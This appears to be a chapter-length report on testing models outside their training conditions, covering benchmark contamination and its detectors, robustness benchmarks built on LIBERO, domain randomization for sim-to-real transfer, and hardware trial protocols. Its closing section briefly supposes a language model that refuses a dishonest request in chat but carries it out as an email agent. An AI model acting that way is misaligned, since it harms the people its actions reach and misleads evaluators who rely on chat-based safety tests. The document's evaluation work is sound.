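The right check depends on how the benchmark overlaps with the training data. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, distinguish exact copies of test items, rewordings of them, and other items from the same source. They fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on part of a benchmark and tested it on other questions from it. On TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, the model scored 86.1%, against 26.9% for a model trained without the leaked items. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the score rose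 only from 40.6% to 47.5%. Finding no copied questions therefore does not show that a benchmark is outside the training data.

The best place to start is the provenance records, which list the training data's sources and collection dates. If data collection ended before a benchmark's images or questions existed, the model cannot have trained on copies of them. But an entry such as "web crawl" doesn't show whether the data contain sketches or blurred photographs, so an evaluator also needs to search the data or inspect a sample. Chai and colleagues note that most open models don't come with the access needed to do this. A buyer could require either that access or a search by the developer as a condition of purchase.

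A nearest-neighbor search compares each test item with the closest training item. Evaluators can then report accuracy separately for items with and without close matches, as in the comparison of 35% and 69% for sketches. They should also look at the closest training items themselves, because a training sketch of a cat may not count as a close match for a test sketch of a dog but still makes the style familiar. A search can also confirm that a test is unfamiliar. CLIP's original training data contained almost no images resembling MNIST's handwritten digits, and CLIP classified only 88% of the digits correctly, fewer than a very simple classifier trained on the raw pixels.

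Filtered retraining gives the strongest evidence because it measures performance with the suspected overlap removed. However, each CLIP model in these experiments took several days to train on a machine with four or eight processors, and doing this for the largest current models would rarely be practical. A smaller model can stand in for the large one if the effect doesn't depend much on scale. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) found that on most rendition tests, training only on natural images left CLIP with about 40% of its usual accuracy, whether the dataset held 4 million images or 57 million. The evaluator must also decide where the domain ends, for instance whether a photograph of a tattoo counts as a drawing. Mayilvahanan and colleagues labeled borderline images "ambiguous" and left them out.

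Collecting new data keeps the test examples themselves out of a model's training set, but the model may still have trained on the same kind of data, such as other sketches. The new data should therefore also come from a different source or mechanism. LAION-C has been public since 2025, so an evaluator should check for overlap again before using it on a newer model, even though its makers ask developers not to train on it.

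### Statistical contamination detectors

When developers won't share their training data, evaluators may turn to detectors that infer from a model's behavior whether it trained on a benchmark. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three of them on 25 language models. The detectors gave the right answer in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%, which is not much better than a coin toss. They failed in different ways:

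- LLM Dataset Inference compares the model's predictions on the suspect text with its predictions on similar text that it never trained on. It got 28 of 32 cases right when the comparison text was well matched. With real benchmarks, it wrongly reported that all three sizes of the model OLMo 2 had trained on the training portions of MMLU and DROP, a reading test. The probable cause is that those portions differ from the test portions used for comparison.
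- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates its own comparison text. With only 2,000 documents to learn from, the generated text was so easy to tell from the real text that this difference swamped any sign of training. It got 12 of 32 cases right, rising to 23 with far more data, but most benchmarks are too small to provide that much.
- CoDeC checks whether showing the model other examples from the same dataset makes it less confident, which can happen if it has already trained on that dataset. It gave similar scores to portions the model had trained on and portions it had not, so it can flag a suspicious dataset but cannot identify which part leaked.

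Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that a short period of reinforcement learning after contamination weakened the traces that most detectors rely on. When the contamination came in a final round of fine-tuning, almost all of the ten detection methods they tested performed close to random guessing.

A "clean" result from such a detector is therefore weak evidence that the test items did not leak, and even weaker evidence that the model did not train on similar material from elsewhere. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of the training data remain the most reliable basis for claims about a benchmark's integrity, with statistical detectors as supporting evidence.

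## Robot manipulation benchmarks before and after developers train on them

A benchmark that starts outside the assumed set can end up inside it if developers train on data from the program that generates its tests. This has happened to parts of LIBERO, a popular benchmark from 2023 in which a simulated robot arm does household tasks, such as putting a bowl on a stove or a can of soup in a basket. The standard test has four suites of ten tasks, and a model usually attempts each task 50 times.

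Most models tested on LIBERO are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's next movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on large amounts of images and text, then train it further on demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing each task successfully.

### Test scenes that closely resembled training scenes

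Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are almost identical to its training tasks. Only the objects' starting positions change, by a barely visible amount, while the instruction, objects, surroundings and success condition stay the same. A model can therefore score over 90% by repeating the movements from its demonstrations, without locating the objects or interpreting the instruction.

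In October 2025, Zhou and colleagues tested three models after changing the objects' appearance and positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the surroundings. Success rates fell from over 90% to 0% under some of these changes, mostly when objects moved or the task changed. OpenVLA and π0, two open models, failed completely once the target object moved by more than 0.2 units in the simulator. A newer model, π0.5, still succeeded sometimes at distances up to about 0.4 units.

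Their examples suggest why. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, a model told to pick up the dressing picked up the soup. When they removed it, the arm still reached for where the bottle usually stood and grasped at the air. Replacing the instruction with "xxx" barely changed the movements. These individual cases don't show how common each failure is.

### LIBERO-Plus and the blank instruction

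In the same month, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, measured the problem on a larger scale. They tested ten models under seven types of change. Three of the models had nearly the same score on the standard test but very different weaknesses:

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Camera position or angle | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
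| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background textures | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Sensor noise, such as blur or fog | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

Part of OpenVLA-OFT's advantage under camera changes comes from a second camera on the robot's wrist, which these changes do not affect. A version without the wrist camera scored 16.8%.

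OpenVLA-OFT also seemed robust to reworded instructions, so Fei and colleagues tested whether it used the instruction at all. When they left the instruction blank, success barely changed on the Object suite, where each task is to pick up a particular item, but dropped a lot on the suite of long tasks. When they then named a different object from the same scene, success fell almost to zero. For example, when the instruction was to pick up the butter, the model picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in training.

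Evaluators who ran only a rewording test would have concluded that the model understood language. That test only measures whether behavior stays the same, so a model that ignores the instruction passes. Evaluators should pair it with a test where the correct behavior changes.

The abstract of *LIBERO-Plus* goes too far in concluding that models tend to ignore instructions "completely", since rewording an instruction could not have hurt a model that never used it. In the final version of the benchmark, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 99.0% of reworded trials on the Object suite but only 53.2% on the Goal suite, where the tasks share one scene, so the images don't reveal which task to do.

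### Training on the test generator

Fei and colleagues then used their own perturbation program to produce more than 20,000 successful demonstrations and trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its overall score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The last column of the table below gives the share of the original failures that the training removed.

| Change | In the added training data? | Before | After | Failures removed |
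|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Yes | 55.6% | 92.8% | 84% |
| Sensor noise | Yes | 78.6% | 89.3% | 50% |
| Background | Yes | 91.0% | 93.9% | 32% |
| Lighting | Yes | 92.7% | 94.9% | 30% |
| Object layout | Extra objects only | 68.7% | 77.6% | 28% |
| Wording | Yes | 81.0% | 85.8% | 25% |
| Robot's starting pose | No | 21.7% | 30.3% | 11% |

They conclude that the training improves robustness to "a wide range of unseen environmental variations". The test scenes themselves were new, since the training data used other textures, extra objects and noise settings, and its camera angles differed from the test angles by 5°. But the test camera moves around the scene by 15° to 75°, so a view 5° away is nearly the same. For the camera, the 92.8% mostly shows that the model can interpolate between views made by the same program.

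The robot's starting pose was the only one of the seven types of change that the training data left out entirely, and performance on it improved least. Even that improvement may not reflect robustness learned from the other changes, because another version of OpenVLA-OFT, trained separately on each suite and without any of this data, scored 31.9%. The training data covered layout only in part. It added extra objects to the scene but did not move the target object, because the automatic method for producing demonstrations was unreliable when the target moved.

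A later, independent benchmark, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), tested the model with and without LIBERO-Plus training data on 22 changes made before the robot starts to move. The version trained on that data scored 59.2%, and the version without it scored 59.3%. One change alters the camera's calibration, and both versions scored 0.0% on it in the Goal suite. Most other models also scored close to zero there, so the change may simply be very hard, but the large gain on LIBERO-Plus's camera changes did not carry over to it.

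### The 2026 benchmarks

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also added 20 changes made while the robot is working, such as moving an object partway through the task. Across 17 models, standard success rates ranged from 64% to 98%. They fell to 34–71% with changes made beforehand and 35–82% with changes made during the task.

The timing of a change can matter as much as its type. One model, LingBot-VA, succeeded in 6.3% of trials when the camera changed before the start and 60.8% when it changed partway through. The pattern reversed for changes to the object's target location, with 56.7% success when the target moved before the start and 29.2% when it moved during the task. A developer who has tested only one timing therefore can't assume the result holds for the other.

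The researchers reserved eight of LIBERO's 40 tasks for testing and released 39,390 demonstrations of the other 32 under the same types of change. In one experiment, they trained π0.5 further on eight of the 32 tasks under five families of change, then tested it on the eight reserved tasks under the same five families. Its average success rate rose from 47.9% to 70.1%.

This shows that a model can learn to handle a type of change on some tasks and then handle it on others. It doesn't show whether the model can handle new types of change, because it trained on all five. The researchers note that the tasks were also held out only from the extra training. Most of the gain came from obstacles in the robot's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. Success on the other four types rose by about 9 points on average, and reached only 20.8% under camera changes.

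*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used its perturbations only for evaluation. In November 2026, it tested seven models under 22 perturbations at three strengths, affecting the images, the instruction, the robot's sense of its own position, its movement commands and the scene. Success rates were between 79% and 97% without perturbations and averaged between 40% and 63% with them. Blocking part of the camera image reduced success the most, to about a third of the normal rate.

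Testing at several strengths exposed failures that a mild test would have missed. OpenVLA-OFT kept 60% of its normal success rate under mild motion blur but only 2% under strong blur. Three models failed almost completely when they lost all information about the robot's own position, while the other four barely changed between the mild and strong versions of that test.

The language results also depended heavily on the exact test, and tests with similar descriptions can evidently measure different things. OpenVLA-OFT lost almost all of its normal success rate when Chen and colleagues added a distracting clause, but kept about two thirds of it under the other three language changes, which include paraphrases and typing errors. LIBERO-Plus also includes instructions with irrelevant context, yet OpenVLA-OFT scored about 80% on the benchmark's reworded instructions overall.

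### Models that do well without this training

Some newer models do much better on LIBERO-Plus, and at least one did so without training on its perturbations. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model called ABot-M0 on standard LIBERO demonstrations and then tested it on all 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants. It scored 80.03%, slightly above the 79.5% scored by the model trained on the perturbation program's output.

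The two models had nearly the same total score, but their scores on individual perturbations differed widely. ABot-M0 scored 60.8% when the robot's starting pose changed, twice the specially trained model's score. Under camera changes, it scored 65.7%, while the specially trained model scored 92.8%. A reader could not tell from the totals alone which developer had trained on the perturbations.

Comparisons with the 2025 models slightly favor later models. Fei and colleagues began with 14,000 candidate variants and removed those that all or most of their models solved. The remaining variants are harder than a random sample, and many were kept because those particular models failed them.

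*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports that π0.5 averaged 85.3% on the six LIBERO-Plus perturbations that don't involve language. Cosmos Policy averaged 80.5%, a score the researchers treat as provisional until they have verified their setup. All six models they tested scored between 96.5% and 98.1% on standard LIBERO, and the model that ranked first there came fifth on the perturbations. Standard scores this close together are little help in choosing a robust model.

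They also compared LIBERO-Plus's rewordings with those of a separate benchmark, LIBERO-Para. π0.5 scored 86.0% on LIBERO-Plus's rewordings and 71.3% on LIBERO-Para's, while Cosmos Policy dropped from second place to fifth. The choice of language test could therefore change which of two models a buyer prefers.

The high scores on LIBERO-Plus are good evidence that a model can handle changes in what the robot sees without training on those exact changes, but poor evidence that it can handle changes in what the robot has to do. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a general reasoning model on LIBERO by reinforcement learning, without demonstrations, and compared it with published results for π0.5. Neither model had trained on the perturbations.

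| Test | π0.5 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| LIBERO-Plus, all changes | 85.7% | 62.2% |
| LIBERO-PRO, new task in a familiar scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |
| LIBERO-PRO, objects' positions swapped | 20.8% | 57.5% |

π0.5 is clearly better than the other model on standard LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus, but it tends to repeat the task it learned in each scene, so it fails when the instruction calls for a different one. Tang and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from imitating demonstrations rather than reasoning about the task. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish the cause, but it shows that a good result on one group of held-out changes may not extend to another.

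### Combined changes

Most of these tests make one change at a time, but a robot in a new kitchen may face a different camera angle, lighting and background all at once. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each condition. The model succeeded in 57.3% of trials with the camera moved and 85.75% with a new background.

The simplest prediction for both together assumes that the new background costs the same share of successes whether or not the camera has moved. Using the standard score of 97.1%, the prediction is

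57.3 × 85.75 / 97.1 = 50.6%

The model actually succeeded in 37.7% of trials. The same calculation for some of the other pairs gives:

| Pair of changes | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and background | 50.6% | 37.7% |
| Background and sensor noise | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| Lighting and camera | 48.4% | 39.7% |
| Camera and robot's starting pose | 23.1% | 19.1% |
| Object layout and lighting | 60.7% | 57.2% |

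All 15 pairs fell short of the prediction. Fei and colleagues used a slightly different calculation and found the effect statistically significant for 12 of them. This supports the earlier advice to treat combined changes as outside an assumed set built from single changes. Testing every combination soon requires many tests, since LIBERO-MOR's 22 changes would form 231 pairs even at a single strength.

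*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports a far larger effect, which deserves more caution. Five models succeeded in about 70% to 99% of trials under either of two changes alone, but in 9% to 13% under both. The researchers warn that a drop below the weaker single result does not by itself show that the changes interact. A simpler explanation is also possible, because the test has eight tasks and all five scores under both changes are close to 12.5%, or one in eight. The combination may have made all but one task impossible, or interfered with the program that checks for success. Results for each task, or a human completing the combined tasks by remote control, would help settle this.

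### Rules for keeping a benchmark informative

Maintainers should keep some of their test generators private, as well as the test scenes. LIBERO-Plus's code is public, so any developer can use it to produce thousands of training scenes. Hiding the test scenes would not have prevented the jump to 92.8% under camera changes, because that model had never trained on them. Maintainers have to run the tests themselves if the generator is private, but they can still publish a description and a few sample scenes so that others can judge whether the changes are realistic.

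Keeping separate pools of training and test material is a weaker safeguard, but still worthwhile. *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) provides 20 wordings of each task for training and 50 others for testing, which are harder in specified ways. It also reserves some textures and objects for testing. But the same language model generated both sets of instructions, and the cluttered test scenes contain 6 to 15 obstacles, the same range as in training. The clutter test therefore stays largely inside the assumed uncertainty set, while the tests with new objects do not.

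Maintainers also need to rotate the families of changes, as with image corruptions, and developers can use retired families for practice. When maintainers introduce a new family, they should run several older models on both it and the old one. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a lower score comes from a worse model or a harder test.

Developers should disclose any use of the generator, including for tuning or choosing between versions of a model. They should list the families they used and state how far the training settings were from the test settings. For the LIBERO-Plus model, the disclosure could read: "92.8% under camera changes, after training on views 5° from the test views; 30.3% under changes of starting pose, which were not in the training data." In a good example from another benchmark, RoboTwin, Ma and colleagues note that their training data included randomized scenes, so their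 score on randomized tests does not show that a model trained only on clean scenes would generalize.

Maintainers should also include some tests that combine changes and some tasks where the correct action differs from the one in training. Before releasing a new test, they should confirm that someone or something can complete it. All the scores in this section come from simulation, so a developer who plans to use a real robot also needs trials on one.

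## Testing simulation-trained policies on real hardware

Developers who use domain randomization assume that the real robot will behave like one more sample from the simulator's ranges. If floor friction varied from 0.5 to 1.5 in training and the real floor's friction is 0.9, the policy was trained on floors with similar friction. Developers can't check this assumption by running more tests in the same simulator.

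### What the theory proves

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, proved limits on how much a policy can lose when it moves from simulation to reality. They treat the simulator as a set U of environments, one for each setting of its parameters. The sim-to-real gap of a policy π is

Gap(π) = V*(real) − V(π, real)

where V(π, real) is the return of π in the real environment and V*(real) is the best return any policy could get there. They assume that the real environment belongs to U, although nobody knows which member it is.

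If U is finite, the total gap grows at most roughly with the square root of the episode length H. Making an episode 100 times longer therefore raises the limit on the total gap about tenfold and cuts the limit per step to about a tenth. If every pair of environments differs clearly in at least one situation, the gap grows far more slowly, because a policy with memory can work out which environment it is in and act accordingly.

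The results also require that a policy can get from any state to any other in a limited number of steps on average. Without this, the gap can grow in proportion to H, the worst possible rate. A robot arm that can always return to its starting position meets the requirement, but a walking robot that falls and cannot get up does not.

The proof uses the assumption about U in a short argument. Suppose that U has M environments:

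1. Chen and colleagues construct a reference policy whose gap is at most C in every environment in U.
2. Domain randomization finds the policy with the highest average return over U, so its average gap is also at most C. Its M gaps therefore add up to at most MC.
3. No gap can be negative, so the gap in any one environment is at most MC.

Step 3 limits the real environment's gap only if that environment is in U, because only then is its gap one of the M gaps in the sum. Even then, the limit can be loose. With 20 environments and C = 5, the policy could lose 100 points in the real environment and nothing in the other 19.

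For an infinite set, the limit also depends on how likely a random draw is to land close to the real environment. If that probability is 1%, C is multiplied by 100. Wider ranges can therefore weaken the guarantee. If the real environment is already well inside U, doubling the ranges of ten parameters makes a uniform draw about 1,000 times less likely to land near it.

In *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) studied a method that fits the simulator's parameter distribution to recordings from the real system. They proved that with enough data, the fitted distribution converges on the true parameters. The proof again assumes that some parameter setting reproduces the real system. If a real joint sticks and the simulator can't model sticking, the method will still return parameter values, perhaps with too much friction.

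Fickinger and colleagues also assume that every recorded movement has at least some minimum probability under every distribution they might fit. Developers can use this assumption as a check. If the robot repeatedly moves in ways that are nearly impossible under every parameter setting, the real system is probably outside the assumed set.

### A safety limit broken by a small mismatch

A simulator that is almost right can still give the wrong answer about a safety limit. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, constructed an example in which a policy chooses once between two actions and then stays forever in one of two states. One state gives a reward of 1 and a safety cost of 1 at every step, and the other gives neither. A limit on total cost is then a limit on the probability of entering the costly state. With a mismatch of one percentage point between simulation and reality, the limit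 is 51%:

| Action | Probability of the costly state in every simulator | Probability in reality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 51% | 52% |
| B | 50% | 51% |

Domain randomization chooses action A because it earns more reward and just meets the limit in simulation. In reality, action A breaks the limit and only action B is safe. A smaller mismatch between simulation and reality makes the violation smaller but never removes it. Drawing some simulators more often than others wouldn't help, because all the simulators in this example have the same probabilities.

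The violation is tiny, and it occurs only because the policy uses up the whole safety limit in simulation. A margin of one percentage point would have led to action B. The example is therefore a good argument for a safety margin, but developers need to know how large to make it. As and colleagues proved that

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + [γL / (1 − γ)] × average mismatch

γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future costs count, and L is how sharply future cost changes with the robot's state. The mismatch is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state. If γ is 0.99, the fraction is 99L, so small errors at each step can add up to a large cost. Developers cannot calculate this margin from simulation alone because they don't know the mismatch.

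SPiDR estimates the gap between simulation and reality from how much simulators with different parameters differ in their predictions of the robot's next state, and adds a penalty where the predictions differ. This is sensible when the real system is close to the simulated ones. But simulators that all leave out the same effect may make similar predictions that are all wrong.

As and colleagues tested their method, SPiDR, in five trials on a remote-controlled race car and ten on a four-legged robot. Ordinary domain randomization met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both real robots, while SPiDR stayed within the limit on both. These are few trials, but the same pattern appeared on the four-legged robot when they repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm.

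### What wider ranges leave out

Ma, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Skill Transfer and Discovery for Sim-to-Real Learning*, argue that domain randomization can fix only the differences that developers can model, such as an inaccurate mass. They list aerodynamics, contact effects and response delays among those it cannot handle. Wear belongs on the list too. Wider parameter ranges may fail to cover these effects for different reasons:

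- **Contact effects:** A soft fingertip deforms and sticks to an object. A rigid simulated fingertip does neither, whatever its friction.
- **Delays:** If the simulator carries out every command immediately, it has no delay setting to widen.
- **Aerodynamics:** A drone gets extra lift from its own airflow near the ground. Changing its simulated mass has the same effect at every height.
- **Wear:** A worn gear can develop slack, so that the motor turns slightly before the joint moves. A simulator without slack cannot reproduce this at any setting.

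Developers can cover some of these effects by adding them to the simulator. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI project that trained a five-fingered robot hand in simulation. The team added models of delay and motor slack, then randomized their settings. Domain randomization can therefore account for delays, but only if developers think to model them.

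The same project shows that a model can be wrong in its structure as well as its parameter values. In the original simulator, the last two joints of each finger moved about the same distance. On the real hand, the joint nearer the palm bent first. Widening the old model's parameter ranges would probably not have reproduced this. Akkaya and colleagues found the difference by sending the same commands to the simulated and real hands and comparing the movements. They then added a simulated tendon and pulleys to each finger and recalibrated the model, which improved performance significantly.

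### Automatic domain randomization

With ordinary domain randomization, developers choose each range by hand. Akkaya and colleagues introduced automatic domain randomization (ADR), which adjusts the ranges during training. For the hand's control policy, each range starts as a single value calibrated to the real robot. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. Choose one parameter at random, set it to the lower or upper end of its range, and draw the other parameters from their current ranges.
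2. Run the policy and record its score for that end of the range.
3. After enough runs, average the scores. If the average is above a high threshold, extend the range at that end. If it is below a low threshold, shorten it.

Between these tests, the policy trains on environments drawn from the current ranges.

The ranges widen as long as the policy performs well within them, so their final width depends on the policy's ability rather than on measurements of the world. A range may therefore extend well past anything the robot will encounter, or exclude an ordinary condition in which the policy performs poorly.

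ADR also never adds new parameters to the simulation. It can widen the range of cube sizes or finger friction, but if developers leave out sticking joints, the policy never trains with them. Akkaya and colleagues tried to account for missing effects by using randomly generated neural networks to disturb the simulation. This makes training more varied, but it is hard to know which real effects the disturbances resemble.

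### Simulator scores and real scores

Akkaya and colleagues compared simulated and real performance on a task simpler than the Rubik's Cube. The hand had to turn a block to one target orientation after another until it dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 successes. They tested seven policies, with 500 simulated trials and ten real trials for each:

| Policy | Mean successes in simulation | Mean successes on the robot (± standard error) |
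|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges | 42.5 | 2.7 ± 1.1 |
| ADR, small ranges | 21.0 | 1.4 ± 0.9 |
| ADR, medium ranges | 34.4 | 3.2 ± 1.2 |
| ADR, large ranges | 40.5 | 13.3 ± 3.6 |
| ADR, extra-large ranges | 45.0 | 16.0 ± 4.0 |
| ADR, largest ranges | 46.7 | 32.0 ± 6.4 |
| Policy from an earlier project | 33.8 | 4.0 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst policies in simulation were also the best and worst on the robot, and the rank correlation between the two columns is 0.75. But the policy with hand-chosen ranges ranked third in simulation and sixth on the robot. The simulated test used those same ranges, so it tested that policy only inside its assumed uncertainty set. The ADR policy with large ranges, trained for the same time, scored slightly lower than that policy in simulation but about five times higher on the robot.

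Policies trained on wider ranges performed better on the real hand, although wider ranges can weaken the guarantee, according to the theory described above. Both can be true if the real hand's parameters were outside the narrower ranges. The policies with the widest ranges also trained for longer and on a larger scale, which probably explains part of their advantage.

Real scores can also go out of date. The policy from the earlier project averaged 18.8 successes in its original tests but only 4.0 when the team retested it. Akkaya and colleagues think this was because the setup had changed. They also say their best policy, which averaged 32.0, significantly beat the original 18.8. But with ten trials each, the difference is only about 1.6 standard errors, so chance could explain it.

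Simulator scores predicted real performance even less well for the network that estimated the cube's orientation from camera images. When trained without domain randomization, the network had an average error of 4.0° in simulation and 128.8° on real images. When trained with randomization, it had errors of 6.5° and 7.8°. A developer who chose the version with the lower simulated error would have picked the one that was useless on the robot.

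A simulator may predict one kind of error better than another, even for the same networks. Akkaya and colleagues tested four vision networks on the block task. Ranking them by orientation error gave the same order in simulation and reality, but ranking them by position error gave exactly opposite orders. The real position errors were all between 7.9 and 8.5 mm, so that reversal reflects only small differences between the networks.

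### Disturbances absent from training

OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) reports that the finished system solved the cube 60% of the time for scrambles that take 15 face rotations to undo and 20% of the time for the hardest scrambles, which take 26. That summary doesn't give the number of attempts. If each rate came from ten attempts, as in the block tests, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 31–83% and 6–51%.

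OpenAI also ran out-of-set tests on the real hand, disturbing it in ways that were absent from training. MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube* lists a rubber glove, fingers tied together and prodding with a stuffed giraffe. The glove and tied fingers changed the hand's mechanics in ways that a simulator might easily leave out.

MIT Technology Review reports that the hand solved the cube under these disturbances. OpenAI claims only that the hand could perform most individual flips and face rotations under every disturbance, though below its best performance. A full solution needs a long run of successful moves, so a hand that manages most moves may still rarely finish. The tests are good evidence that the policy didn't fail completely outside its training conditions, but they don't give a failure rate for any disturbance.

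The project also tested the policy with a broken joint, but in simulation, where the team could average over 10,000 trials. The policy took longer to flip the cube just after the joint broke, then returned to its earlier speed as it adapted. Ten real trials would have been too few to measure that recovery well.

### Image robustness and success on a surgical robot

Developers sometimes test robustness by altering recorded camera images and measuring how much a policy's planned movements change. This needs no robot, but it may not help them choose the best policy. *FlowScope* (Han, Schmidt et al., 2026) compared policies that learned from human demonstrations to pick up a surgical needle. The policies differed in whether they were pretrained on recordings of surgery to predict the robot's movements, the 3D motion of the scene, or both.

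The researchers applied 12 changes to 400 images, including blur, noise, altered brightness and a blocked area. They measured how much farther the planned movements then landed from the demonstrated ones. Separately, they tested the policies on a real surgical robot under normal viewing conditions:

| Pretraining | Added error from image changes | Success, 50 real trials | Success, 20 real trials in another session |
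|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 mm | 54% | 70% |
| Robot movements | 0.19 mm | 60% | 70% |
| Robot movements and scene motion | 0.30 mm | – | 80% |
| Scene motion | 0.19 mm | 90% | 100% |

Robustness to the image changes did not correspond to success on the robot. The policy pretrained on scene motion alone succeeded far more often than the one without pretraining, but the image changes affected the two almost equally. The policy pretrained on both kinds of data was the least robust but had the second-highest success rate.

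Han and colleagues point out that the policies differ only when their own actions determine what they see next. If the robot misses the needle, for example, it has to recover from a position that the demonstrations rarely contain. A test on recorded images never requires the policy to make that recovery.

The finding covers only four policies, and the real trials did not include blurred or blocked images. Image robustness might predict success well in an operating room with a dirty lens. The result is a reason not to substitute an image test for robot trials, but evaluators who expect poor images should still test robustness to them.

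### A protocol for hardware trials

The following protocol is for comparing two policies before one of them goes into use:

1. **Freeze both policies.** Write down what counts as success, the time limit and the number of trials before anyone sees a result. Count aborted trials as failures unless a rule written in advance excludes them.
2. **Have someone outside the training team choose the disturbances.** This person should have the list of randomized parameters, so that they can choose effects missing from it, along with any records of past failures. The training team should not learn the choices until the policies are frozen.
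3. **Hide which policy is running.** The people who reset the scene and judge success should see only a code. Otherwise, they may place an object more helpfully for the policy they favor, or give it the benefit of the doubt in a close case.
4. **Alternate the policies in random order.** Use the same starting positions for both, in the same session.
5. **Repeat a reference test.** Run an older policy under fixed conditions at the start and end of each session. If its score changes, the hardware may have changed too.
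6. **Report every condition separately.** Give the number of successes, the number of trials and a confidence interval for each.

If one policy moves in a recognizable way, it may be impossible to completely hide from the judge which policy is running. The judge can then decide whether the trial succeeded from a photograph of the final scene, as long as the success rule doesn't depend on how the robot got there.

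FlowScope's trials are a good model for the choice of starting positions and the reporting. Han and colleagues used the same ten needle positions for every policy, all of them absent from the training data. They tested five saved versions of each policy on each position, for 50 trials in all. They also gave Wilson intervals, a type of confidence interval that works reasonably well with few trials. For a success rate p in n trials, the 95% interval is

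[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

At an observed success rate of 80%, the interval narrows slowly as trials are added:

| Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49–94% |
| 40 of 50 | 67–89% |
| 160 of 200 | 74–85% |

The confidence interval formula assumes independent trials. FlowScope's 50 trials reused ten needle positions, and the weaker policies repeatedly failed on the same three positions, so the intervals are probably too narrow for new needle positions. Pooling five saved versions is a fair way to compare training methods, but a hospital would use only one, and each was tested only ten times per task.

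Testing both policies from the same starting positions makes the comparison more sensitive. On a harder task that involved passing the needle between instruments, FlowScope's policy got further than the policy without pretraining in 31 matched trials and less far in four. A split this uneven would very rarely occur by chance.

Evaluators should also report disturbances to sensing, dynamics and actuation separately, because each calls for a different repair:

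| Part of the system | Possible disturbances |
|---|---|
| Sensing | A shifted camera, a dirty lens, a missing position signal |
| Dynamics | A heavier object, a slippery surface, a glove on the hand |
| Actuation | Delayed commands, a weak motor, a sticking joint |

A failure in one of these tests may not be caused by the control policy. A glove, for instance, changes the grip but can also hide the fingers from a camera. Replacing one part of the system with a more reliable one can help to find the cause. Akkaya and colleagues used a cube with built-in sensors for many experiments, so that errors in reading its faces from camera images would not affect their tests of the control policy. If a policy works with such a cube but fails with an ordinary one, the vision system is the likely cause.

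Each disturbance should start before the task in some trials and partway through in others. In the LIBERO tests, simulated robot arms sometimes coped with a disturbance at one of these times but failed at the other. OpenAI's robot hand was also most likely to fail during its first few moves, while it was still adapting to the real cube, so tests should include the start of the task.

### The case for simulation

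Hardware trials are slow. Testing two policies under six disturbances and an undisturbed condition, with 20 trials of each combination, would take 280 trials. At five minutes each, that is about 23 hours of robot time, not counting repairs. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that real attempts also use equipment and energy, often need a person to supervise or reset the scene, and can damage objects. Akkaya and colleagues limited their real tests to seven policies because trials on the robot were expensive.

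Some tests are too dangerous to run on hardware first. A simulated walking robot can fall down stairs thousands of times without hurting anyone. Simulated tests are also easier to repeat, because an evaluator can restore the exact starting state and change only one parameter, while a real robot hand wears a little with every trial.

A sensible plan is to use simulation to reject weak policies and find disturbances that cause failures, then use hardware trials to test the best candidates and the effects the simulator leaves out. Evaluators should also run a few policies with middling simulator scores on the robot. If they test only the top scorers, they cannot tell whether a policy rejected in simulation would have worked better in reality.

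## Testing language models on scenarios unlike their safety training

Developers collect or generate example situations, train a language model to behave well in them, and hope that it will behave well elsewhere. As with web-trained image models, the assumed set is whatever the training data happen to cover. For language models, this includes the examples' subjects and wording, the tools they give the model, and the habits of the person or model that wrote them.

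*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) splits this hope into two assumptions. Good conduct must carry over from training both to new real-world situations and to a new scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and lets it act. A model that refuses a dishonest request in a chat window might still carry it out as an email agent.

### Shared templates, graders and subjects

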